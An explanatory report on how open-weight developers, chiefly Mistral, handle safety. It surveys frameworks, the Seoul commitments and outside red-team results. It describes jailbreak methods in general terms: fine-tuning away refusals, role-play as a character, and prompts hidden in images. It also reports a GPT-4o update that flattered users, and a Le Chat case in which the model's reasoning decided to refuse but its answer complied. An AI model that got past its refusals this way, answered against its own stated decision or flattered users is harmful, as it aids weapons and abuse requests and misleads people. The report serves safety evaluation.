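# Safety practice at Western open-weight AI developers such as Mistral and Meta

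## Open weights and the safety practices that can be copied

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known Western developers are Mistral AI, based in Paris, and Meta, which built the Llama series. OpenAI joined them in August 2025 with two models under the name gpt-oss. The laboratories that build the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish policies on severe risks, test models for dangerous capabilities before release and add safeguards against misuse. Most of these practices developed around closed models, which users reach only through servers that the developer or a partner controls. A company that publishes its weights gives up that control, so it cannot use some of the practices, and others become more important.

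### What publication does

A large language model is a fixed sequence of calculations that uses billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and some standard software has the model.

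Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copying its weights costs little. Publishing the weights lets people who could never spend that much adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, run it on their own machines so that sensitive data stays there, and examine its inner workings. Most of these models are not open source in the usual sense because their developers withhold the training data and code, and Meta also attaches restrictive licence conditions to Llama. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties that distinguish downloadable models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, the developer's inability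 to withdraw access, and its inability to monitor use.

Developers cannot withdraw open weights once people have copied them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can delete a model's page, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies already on other people's disks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI put the previous version back. OpenAI cannot do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. It could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

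Any company can make an open-weight release, whatever its main source of income. OpenAI, for example, sells access to GPT-5 through its own servers and has also released the weights of gpt-oss. A company with an open-weight business model earns its main income from the models it publishes, through hosting, customisation and support. Mistral is the nearest Western example, though it has also sold models whose weights it did not release. Publishing a model's weights changes which safeguards work, while the source of a company's income may change how much it can spend on safeguards and whether it already has testing staff, funded by a closed product, who can also test its open models.

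### Six practices

Most of what a leading laboratory does before release to address severe misuse falls under six practices, and outsiders can look for each one at any developer.

1. A published safety framework. The developer names the severe risks it worries about, sets capability thresholds, and commits itself to particular steps when a model reaches one. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known biological threat.
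2. Dangerous-capability evaluation before release. Testers set the model questions and tasks that bear on a feared harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work or breaking into a computer system, and compare its answers with those of experts. Some run trials in which one group of people works with the model and another without it.
3. Refusal training and guard models. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user.
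4. Adversarial fine-tuning. The developer plays the attacker against its own model, training away the refusals and training in harmful skills, and then repeats the dangerous-capability tests on the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before publishing it.
5. Outside testing before release. Independent testers, such as a government institute or a specialist firm, get access while the developer can still delay or change the model.
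6. A published system card. This is the developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and limitations, which other researchers can check.

Safety frameworks vary a good deal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that only nine set capability thresholds. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, set none and focused mainly on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code.

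### Which of them survive publication

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the standard safety measures by whether they depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model. It was produced by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights and so has a stake in open release remaining acceptable. The sorting does not depend on that stake, and Casper and colleagues describe the same loss of safety measures under open release.

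| Measure | After publication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use, identity checks, account bans | Lost | Users run the model on their own machines |
| Filters on the developer's servers | Lost | Prompts and answers no longer pass through those servers |
| Guard model published beside the weights | Optional | Anyone can run the main model without it |
| Refusal training | Present but removable | Further training can undo it |
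| Choice of training data | Mostly survives | A user cannot switch back on what the model never learned |
| Framework, evaluations, adversarial fine-tuning, outside testing, system card | Unaffected | The developer does this work before release or alongside it |

Guard models still have some value. Tse and colleagues note that they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own protections.

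Refusal training can be reversed because of the order in which a model learns. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, fits the weights to an enormous body of text, including whatever it contains about pathogens or software weaknesses. Refusal training then makes a comparatively small adjustment so that the model refuses certain kinds of requests, but most of the underlying knowledge remains. Anyone who has the weights can use the same procedure to reverse that adjustment, by training the model further on examples in which it answers such requests.

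In the research that Tse and colleagues review, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples was enough to remove a model's refusals, and attackers could prompt the safety-trained model to write the examples for them. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens refusals too, so users can do this by accident. Several research groups have tried to build models that resist such changes. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but that when a second team attacks, the best defences hold for only several hundred training steps. Even a defence that held for thousands of steps would offer limited protection, because that much training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

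Training data is the better place to act, because filtering out dangerous material before pre-training leaves much less for an attacker to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), endorsed by more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, calls data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a result in which filtering resisted adversarial fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works when the developer removes a whole scientific field, but does little about general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Offensive hacking is a hard case because network defenders need the same knowledge. And a model with no knowledge of biological weapons could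 still answer questions about them if a user pasted the relevant textbook or paper into the prompt.

Developers of open models can still use the practices in the table's last row, but publishing the weights raises the standard for them. The developer of a closed model can test it as customers will use it, with refusals and filters in place. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open model should test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced user could make from the weights, and should treat a given threshold as crossed at a lower level of measured capability. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore becomes necessary, and outside testers need the weights themselves, since attackers will have them. Developers can also open access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI gave wider access through its servers,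 and it released the weights last.

A smaller developer that trails the leaders may still be acting reasonably if it tests lightly. The risk that matters to society is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model well behind the best ones adds little, and for such releases Tse and colleagues accept simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry. But someone has to have measured the model's dangerous capabilities to know that it trails in those as well as in the general rankings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that small increments of risk, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases.

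### The Seoul commitments

Western open-weight developers have committed in writing to much of this list. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen initial signatories included Mistral, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

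AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The only commitment with a deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. In eight numbered paragraphs, the companies agree to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also agree to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if they cannot; in the extreme, they undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other commitments are to assign responsibility and resources internally, to be open with the public about how the companies carry out the commitments, and to explain the role of outsiders. A separate passage affirms current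 best practice, including internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful output) and public reporting of capabilities and limitations.

The text includes four of the six practices almost by name: the framework, the evaluation, the outside testing and the public report. Refusal training fits under its general duty to mitigate, but adversarial fine-tuning does not appear. The text does not restrict publishing weights, and its security clauses cover only unreleased weights. However, a developer that publishes its weights has fewer mitigations available, so the promise not to deploy when mitigations fall short ought to apply to it sooner.

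The commitments are voluntary and specify no penalty. They apply to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models lag could argue that the testing duties do not yet apply to it. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Its list included Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere, but not Mistral.

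### How outsiders can observe uptake

The evidence comes from the developer's documents, tests by other people and the model's own behaviour. Open weights make behaviour unusually easy to check because anyone can download the model and test it without the developer's permission. Testers can send it harmful requests and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the harmful output. This test reflects any refusal training in the weights but misses any filter the developer runs on its hosted version.

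Developers' documents are harder to interpret, especially when they don't mention a practice. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025, each from a different organisation and none from Mistral or Meta. All five American developers and one of the five Asian developers, Alibaba, wrote at least a few sentences about data curation for safety. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss, and no developer documented tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or methods for tracing copies. Casper and colleagues warn against treating these results as a scorecard, since a developer may have used a technique without describing it, or may have skipped it because no effective version exists.

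The Seoul commitments also let signatories withhold details that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information, though signatories promise to share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. A company could therefore test a model for help with biological weapons, brief its government and publish nothing without breaking the commitments. Lists compiled by other organisations also have gaps. The March 2025 edition of METR's comparison left IBM and Samsung out of its count of twelve, although a footnote mentioned that they had published similar documents.

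Safety frameworks and system cards count as practices only when the developer publishes them, so a careful search that finds neither is good evidence that the developer has not adopted them. Evaluations, adversarial fine-tuning and outside tests can happen in private, so a missing report shows only that the developer has not reported them. Refusal training can be checked without any document because testers can measure its effect directly.

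Published commitments can also make a company's safety practice look better than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies can also be late in keeping specific promises. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to allow testing of their systems before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

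## What outside testers found in Mistral's models

Several outside groups have measured how often Mistral's models comply with harmful requests, and most found higher rates than in the models they chose for comparison. Their estimates of the gap differ widely because they used different attacks and comparison models.

### Enkrypt AI's test of the Pixtral models

Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells software for detecting and blocking harmful AI output, sent adversarial prompts to two Mistral models for its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025). The models, Pixtral-12B and Pixtral-Large (25.02), accept images as well as text. Testers reached Pixtral-Large through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from many developers, and Pixtral-12B through Mistral's own platform. Because they did not run downloaded weights, the results describe the models as customers received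 them, including any default filters on either service.

The testers used 500 prompts to try to get text about the sexual exploitation of children, in four subcategories: sexual acts, exploitation material, blackmail and grooming. They used another 200 to try to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They modelled the prompts on tactics people use to get past content filters, then turned each into an image-text pair. The models replied only in text.

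Human reviewers checked the answers. For the exploitation prompts, they looked for implicit compliance, suggestive language or a failure to disengage, so an answer could count as unsafe without containing usable instructions. For the CBRN prompts, they considered quality, relevance and whether the answer violated policy. The company does not describe any check by a chemist or biologist on whether the information was correct. The attack success rate is therefore a better measure of how willing the models were to answer than of how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

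On average, 68 per cent of the prompts succeeded across the two models, and the rate for CBRN prompts was 90 per cent. Together these figures imply a rate for exploitation prompts of about 59 per cent if the average weighted every prompt equally, or about 46 per cent if it weighted the two categories equally. The company put Pixtral's rate for exploitation text at 60 times that of two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its rate for CBRN at 18 to 40 times theirs. In its press release of 8 May 2025, Enkrypt AI (2025) attributed the failures to instructions hidden in image files and said that any multimodal model could have such weaknesses.

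### Where a multiple of sixty comes from

The ratio of 60 is large partly because the closed models complied with so few exploitation prompts. Even if Pixtral had complied with all 500, a ratio of 60 would mean that the closed models complied with only about eight, or 1.7 per cent. If Pixtral's rate was 59 per cent, the closed models complied with about five. Had Pixtral behaved the same way, the ratio would have fallen to about 30 if the closed models had complied with ten prompts, and risen to almost 100 if they had complied with three.

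The CBRN range is just as sensitive. If Pixtral's rate was 90 per cent, a ratio of 18 implies 5 per cent for the comparison models, or ten prompts out of 200, and a ratio of 40 implies a little over 2 per cent, or four to five prompts. The difference between the two ratios may therefore be only five or six answers. The company gave the higher ratio in its opening summary and the lower one in its detailed findings on Pixtral-Large.

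Pixtral answers nine CBRN prompts in ten, which is a serious weakness however other models behave. Because of the arithmetic, though, the rates are more informative than the multiples.

The company also described its test inconsistently. The main text compares Pixtral with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while the caption of the opening chart lists "claude-3-sonnet", an older model, and "gpt-4.0". The National Law Review's version of the announcement, *Multimodal AI at a Crossroads*, also names Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the caption is probably mistaken. More importantly, the company lists chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science as the CBRN categories when explaining its method, but describes queries about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity when giving the 90 per cent figure. It is therefore unclear exactly which prompts the figure covers.

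Enkrypt has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it sells the continuous automated testing, guardrails and monitoring that its report recommends. That is a reason to expect a dramatic presentation, but it isn't evidence that the reported rates are wrong.

The choice of comparison models also had a large effect. In July 2025 Enkrypt AI (2025) reported that CBRN attacks combining text and images succeeded 52 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, another closed model. If Enkrypt had used Gemini as the baseline for Pixtral, and the prompts had been comparable, the CBRN multiple would have been about 1.7. Because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are both closed, the Pixtral test cannot show whether Mistral trained its models less thoroughly to refuse or open-weight models in general refuse less.

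Multiples like Pixtral's 60 should not be ranked against one another, because each depends on how often the comparison model fails. Enkrypt AI's earlier *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content, Security Research* (February 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. DeepSeek-R1 failed 45 per cent of the harmful-content tests, which implies a rate of about 4 per cent for o1. Against a model that failed only 1 per cent of the tests, DeepSeek-R1's multiple would have been 45.

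The CBRN multiples have the same problem. The company gave a multiple of 3.5 for DeepSeek-R1, measured against o1 and Claude 3 Opus, but that figure is compatible with any baseline up to 29 per cent. The raw rates of 45 and 68 per cent are closer together, but they do not give a fair ranking either, because the two tests covered different harms and only the Pixtral test relied on images.

### Other measurements of the gap

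Appen, a company that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, tested Pixtral-12B in May and June 2025 and reported the results in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025). Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 726 prompts seeking illegal, deceptive or unethical content, and 17 annotators rated the answers for harm on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written them. The attacks succeeded 62 per cent of the time against Pixtral-12B, compared with 39 per cent against Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus, 19 per cent against GPT-4o and 11 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

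In the same data, the multiple is much larger if only the worst answers count. On prompts with images, 21.7 per cent of the ratings for Pixtral-12B were "extremely harmful", the top of the scale, which is about 31 times the 0.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A multiple of 60 is therefore believable for child sexual exploitation, where the harm is so severe that a well-trained model almost never complies, but it does not describe how Pixtral handles harmful requests in general.

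Ford and colleagues also found little sign that Pixtral was especially vulnerable to images. They paired each image prompt with a text-only equivalent, and attacks on Pixtral-12B succeeded 61 per cent of the time with images and 64 per cent without.

The team later sent the same prompts to successor models. Pixtral-Large had an attack success rate of 60 per cent on text prompts and 50 per cent on image prompts, against 26 to 27 per cent for GPT-5 and 19 to 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's model was still the most vulnerable, but the gap had narrowed to a factor of two to three, partly because the newer American models refused less often than their predecessors. The ranking is more reliable than the trend, because the team's two write-ups give different first-round figures, such as 61 and 72 per cent for Pixtral-12B on image prompts.

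In October 2025, Kumar, Birur and colleagues at Enkrypt published a more careful CBRN study, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*. They tested ten models with 200 new prompts and 180 from an existing benchmark, FORTRESS. They sent each prompt as a plain request, in disguised or encoded text, and inside nested layers of role-play. Two raters classified every answer, and an arbitration step settled their disagreements.

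The three forms of CBRN attack succeeded against Mistral Small 89 to 96 per cent of the time, the worst result of the ten models tested. Claude Opus 4 had the best, at 2 to 28 per cent. Most models resisted plain requests fairly well but were much more vulnerable to role-play, which raised the success rate from 27 to 84 per cent for GPT-4.1 and just as steeply for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral Small was only slightly worse than GPT-4.1 against the strongest attack, but much worse against plain requests, which take no skill to write. The researchers tested "mistral-small-latest", a label that Mistral moves to each new version, so it does not identify a fixed model.

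The results show how much the multiple depends on the comparison model and the type of attack. The comparison rates in the first row are calculated from the company's multiples.

| Test | Mistral model | Comparison model | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI, CBRN prompts with images | Pixtral, 90% | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 2–5% | 18–40 |
| Ford and colleagues, mixed harms | Pixtral-12B, 62% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11% | 5.6 |
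| Ford and colleagues, mixed harms | Pixtral-12B, 62% | GPT-4o, 19% | 3.3 |
| Kumar and colleagues, plain CBRN requests | Mistral Small, 89–96% | GPT-4.1, 27% | 3.3–3.6 |
| Kumar and colleagues, CBRN requests in role-play | Mistral Small, 89–96% | GPT-4.1, 84% | 1.1 |

Weak refusals in Mistral's models predate Pixtral. *Evaluating Mistral 7B Instruct Jailbreak Vulnerabilities* tested version 3 of a small, older Mistral model with 3,200 adversarial text prompts. The average success rate was 74.2 per cent, rising to 87.5 per cent for child-abuse content and 91 per cent for privacy violations. Three automatic classifiers voted on whether the model had refused. These rates probably overstate the harm, because they count every answer that wasn't a refusal, whether or not it was of any use.

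### Mistral's reply

Davies reported Mistral's response for Euronews in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. A spokesperson said the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. They also called red-teaming for child sexual abuse material essential work and said "we are partnering with Thorn on the topic". Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, had worked with Mistral in 2024 on a commitment to build child safety into Mistral's technology.

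Thorn told Euronews that it was not working with Mistral on any red-teaming, although the two were in discussions. Both statements could be true if Mistral meant the 2024 commitment or the discussions, but either way, Thorn was not testing Mistral's models when the Pixtral results came out. In the remarks Davies quotes, Mistral did not dispute the success rates or address the CBRN findings.

Mistral AI declares zero tolerance of child sexual abuse material in its *Usage Policy*, which restricts what customers may do but has no effect on what a downloaded model will write.

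### Hazard benchmarks and adversarial tests

Mistral's models have done better on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It tests systems with single prompts in twelve hazard categories, including child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, hate and self-harm. Experts write the prompts to resemble requests from ordinary users who have harmful intentions or are at risk. Other AI models judge whether each answer violates the benchmark's guidelines.

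The grades are also ratios, but every system in an edition shares the same baseline, so readers can compare grades within an edition, which they cannot do with Enkrypt's multiples. MLCommons builds the baseline from two of the safest small open-weight models. A "Very Good" system gives less than half as many violating answers as the baseline, a "Good" system between half and one and a half times as many, a "Fair" system more than one and a half times as many, and a "Poor" system more than three times as many.

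Two older versions of Mistral Large earned "Very Good". The February 2024 version earned it on the English test, according to MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402*, which does not specify whether a filter was running. The November 2024 version earned it on the French test, and MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* states that a filter checked its answers. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* accordingly lists this version among complete AI systems, separately from bare models.

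The English edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rated Mistral Large 24.11 and the smaller Ministral 8B "Fair" through Mistral's ordinary service and "Good" with output moderation. It rated GPT-4o "Good" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "Very Good". Of the fifteen systems in the table, only OLMo 7B, a small research model, scored lower than the two Mistral models without moderation.

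The unfiltered grade is more relevant for open-weight models because the filter is optional. Open-weight models can still earn good grades; Google's Gemma 2 9B received "Very Good" in the same table.

A system can be graded "Very Good" on the weapons category with up to 12.2 per cent of its answers in violation on the English test and 15.1 per cent on the French one. MLCommons warns that the benchmark has only "negative predictive power", meaning that it can reveal a weakness but cannot establish that a model is safe.

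A standard hazard benchmark like AILuminate tests how a system responds to direct requests for something harmful, while an adversarial test tries to get around the system's refusals, for instance by rewording or encoding requests or using role-play. MLCommons has built both. Its jailbreak benchmark applies a range of attack techniques and keeps AILuminate's grading rubric, so the drop in a system's grade measures the effect of the attacks.

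MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that in the first trial version, 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack, and the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points. No system improved under attack, and none scored above "Good" for resistance, according to MLCommons. It removed the models' names from the published results, so they contain no identifiable score for Mistral.

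The difference in method can explain much of the inconsistency in Mistral's record. A model may refuse most blunt requests, as a good AILuminate grade suggests, and still comply when a request is disguised. But disguise does not explain why at least 89 per cent of plain CBRN requests succeeded when Kumar and colleagues sent them to Mistral Small. They used different prompts and judges from AILuminate, and a different Mistral model, and no published test has varied these one at a time.

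### Models released since December 2025

The Pixtral results are more than a year old, and Mistral has released several generations of models since. In 2026 an independent researcher ran a small, informal test of six of them. Four were from December 2025 (Mistral Large 3 and three Ministral models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters), and the others were Mistral Small 4 from March 2026 and Mistral Medium 3.5 from May. The test used 30 prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests. The benchmark's automatic grader gives each answer a harm score from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a detailed and convincing one.

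When the researcher sent the requests undisguised, Ministral 8B refused 77 per cent and had an average harm score of 0.17. Small 4 and Medium 3.5 refused 93 to 97 per cent, with scores of 0.03 to 0.04, which put them level with a group of smaller open-weight models from other developers.

The improvement is plausible, but Ministral 8B refused 23 of only 30 prompts and the newer models refused 28 or 29. With so few prompts, Ministral 8B's true compliance rate could be anywhere from 11 to 41 per cent. A model that complied with two of the 30 could have a true rate as high as 21 per cent, so the ranges overlap. Microsoft researchers separately measured a success rate of 30.5 per cent for Ministral 8B on StrongREJECT, which supports the figure for the older model but not the size of the change.

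The researcher then repeated the requests, instructing the models to answer as a well-known fictional or historical character. The harm scores of all six Mistral models rose to between 0.45 and 0.51, while the average for the comparison group stayed at about 0.04. Villains raised the scores most, but heroic characters also raised them somewhat. The researcher used their first attempt at the wording and did not try to optimise it.

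This second result is much stronger evidence than the first, because scores rose for every Mistral model tested, and for the two newest the increase was more than ten times the starting score. However, the comparison models had between 8 and 26 billion parameters, so the test included no rival on the scale of Mistral Large 3. It also included no leading closed models, and GPT-4.1's results in the October 2025 study show that role-play can get past their safeguards too.

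The two results suggest that Mistral has trained its newer models to recognise a harmful request made on its own, but that a change of setting still overrides this training. Refusal training of this kind gives some protection against casual misuse, but little against someone who has read a single guide to getting round refusals. That person needs neither the weights nor any technical skill.

Mistral's hosted chat service, Le Chat, had the same weakness. Its faster mode complied with character-based requests after at most a few adjustments, and its slower reasoning mode took longer but also complied. In one exchange about a biological toxin, the model's written reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but its answer complied. The researcher reported the problem to Mistral.

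## What Mistral has signed, published and released

For most of the six practices, the evidence has to come from Mistral itself. The company has made written safety promises since 2024. In October 2026 it published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, after outside partners had tested it for about three weeks.

### Promises without a published framework

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, agreeing to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of such documents, lists Mistral as one of six signatories that had not done so. The others were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now Z.AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, still found no framework from Mistral in July 2026, when it gave the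 company a failing grade.

Press coverage of Large 4 gives no sign that Mistral has published a framework since. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, titled after the model's nickname, covers the planned security tests and the model's refusals but does not mention a framework, though a short news report could easily leave one out. Mistral may also have written a framework that only regulators have seen, but a private document would not meet the Seoul promise to publish one.

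Mistral's lack of published thresholds matters more now that its models are stronger. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral concedes that the new model could make real cyberattacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards accordingly. Outsiders cannot tell how much help to attackers Mistral would accept, or what result would have led it to withhold the weights.

Mistral has also promised to check models for their potential to generate child sexual abuse material, through red-teaming or phased deployment, and to add mitigations before hosting them. It also says it will "endeavor to provide information about our models", including a section on child safety. The Pixtral results give reason to doubt how thoroughly Mistral carried out such checks.

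### Three releases compared

Since the end of 2025 Mistral has published the weights of two successive flagship models and, between them, a smaller general-purpose one.

| | Large 3 | Small 4 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2 December 2025 | 16 March 2026 | Preview 6 October 2026, weights 29 October |
| Parameters, total and active | 675 billion, 41 billion | 119 billion, 6 billion | About 1 trillion, about 50 billion |
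| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Mistral's own modified MIT licence |
| Safety results at release | None known | None in the announcement | Refusal rate for malicious cyber requests |
| Outside testing before the weights came out | None known | None in the announcement | Security firms, vetted partners, state authorities |

All three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. The active parameters are the ones used at any one step.

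Mistral's announcement of Small 4 (2026) gave figures for speed, throughput and answer length but described no safety tests. It referred customers to an "AI Governance Hub" for technical documentation, which may include some safety material. Mistral also reported that Small 4 matched or beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on three benchmarks. OpenAI had put gpt-oss-120b through adversarial fine-tuning before release, so this result weakens any case for testing Small 4 lightly.

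The Large 3 documentation is similarly thin. Hugging Face's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a copy of the model card, gives the model's size, hardware and intended uses. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a catalogue page for developers, lists every entry on training and testing data as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA advises companies that build on the model to test it further for their own purposes, and repeats this advice in *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*. The advice is sensible for a bank or a hospital but does not address people who download the model to misuse it.

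Because Mistral does not disclose its training data, outsiders also cannot find out whether it filtered dangerous biology out of the data for these models. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, covers Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from 2025. The report scores it zero on all twenty items about training data and quotes the company's general position: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

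### What testing came before the Large 4 weights

Mistral released Large 4 more carefully than its predecessors. It first opened the model to customers on its own servers and promised the weights by the end of the month. Mistral wrote that during this preview, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were red-teaming a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". The weights appeared on 29 October, as Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) and news.at reported.

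This is the closest Mistral has come to the leading laboratories' practice. Because moderation was reduced, the tests more closely reflected what an attacker could get from the weights. Mistral has not described any adversarial fine-tuning.

The timing limits how much reassurance the tests can give. Mistral did not release the model it had previewed. It says that three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, produced "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity. The release came only 23 days after the preview, so the final version may have existed for just a few days before anyone could download it. Partners may have tested intermediate versions during training, but Mistral does not say so in its description of the work.

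Mistral's account of the partner work mostly covers what the model does well. The company says that security vendors evaluated the model's "strengths in vulnerability reproduction and patching", and it quotes Booz Allen, an American consultancy, on how many flaws the model found and at what cost. These findings are useful to customers, but a risk assessment would have to report what an unskilled attacker could do with the model that they could not do before. At least one partner still had much of its testing to do. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), published the day after the weights came out, reports that Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, intended to test the model in depth. According to news.at, Mistral also says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models to understand their capabilities.

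Mistral highlights one safety figure, a refusal rate of 96.6 per cent on malicious cyber requests, the highest it measured among open models. In its chart, the preview version refused 95 per cent, Kimi K3 94, GLM-5.3 87, Google's Gemma 4 31B 84 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51. According to Mistral's caption, the 96.6 per cent covers only the cyber-related prompts in three benchmarks, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, though the Russian report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) describes it as a rate for harmful requests in general. Mistral gives no equivalent figure alongside it for chemical or biological weapons, the category in which Pixtral did worst.

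The caption also leaves out whether the testers disguised the requests. Small 4 and Medium 3.5 had already refused plainly worded StrongREJECT prompts at about the same rate, so the new rate does not show that Mistral has fixed its models' weakness to role-play.

Downloaded copies may also refuse less often than the test suggests. Mistral credits the result to the model's "built-in guardrails", which could mean refusal training, filters on Mistral's servers or both. According to the Russian report, the company warns that safeguards on its servers do not automatically apply to copies on other people's machines. The licence also allows further training, which can remove the refusals.

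Mistral has a reasonable defence on marginal risk. In its own chart of the Cyber Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses to score models on finding, reproducing and patching software flaws, Large 4 scores 51 per cent. Two open-weight Chinese models score higher: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 57. An attacker who wanted an open model for this work already had stronger ones. (The chart also contradicts the summary at the top of Mistral's announcement, which says Large 4 leads open models in defensive security.)

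Large 4 leads on one of the index's three parts, a test in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the preview version 82 per cent, against 79 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which attackers could already download. Large 4 trailed on the other two parts.

### Shieldstral, a guard model that anyone can run

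On 4 August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier that is given the rule to apply, in ordinary text, each time someone uses it. Most guard models instead learn a fixed list of harm categories during training, so a company with different rules has to retrain them.

Each request consists of an instruction that gives the context and how strict to be, a query that is a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence, and a document containing the material to judge. The document can be a user's prompt, a model's answer, both together, or an image with or without text. The same format works for checking whether an assistant refused a request and whether a picture is suitable for children.

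Shieldstral does not write an explanation. Like any language model, it computes a raw score for every word it might produce next, and the software reads only the scores for "yes" and "no". If those scores are *y* and *n*, the probability of a violation is

p = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ).

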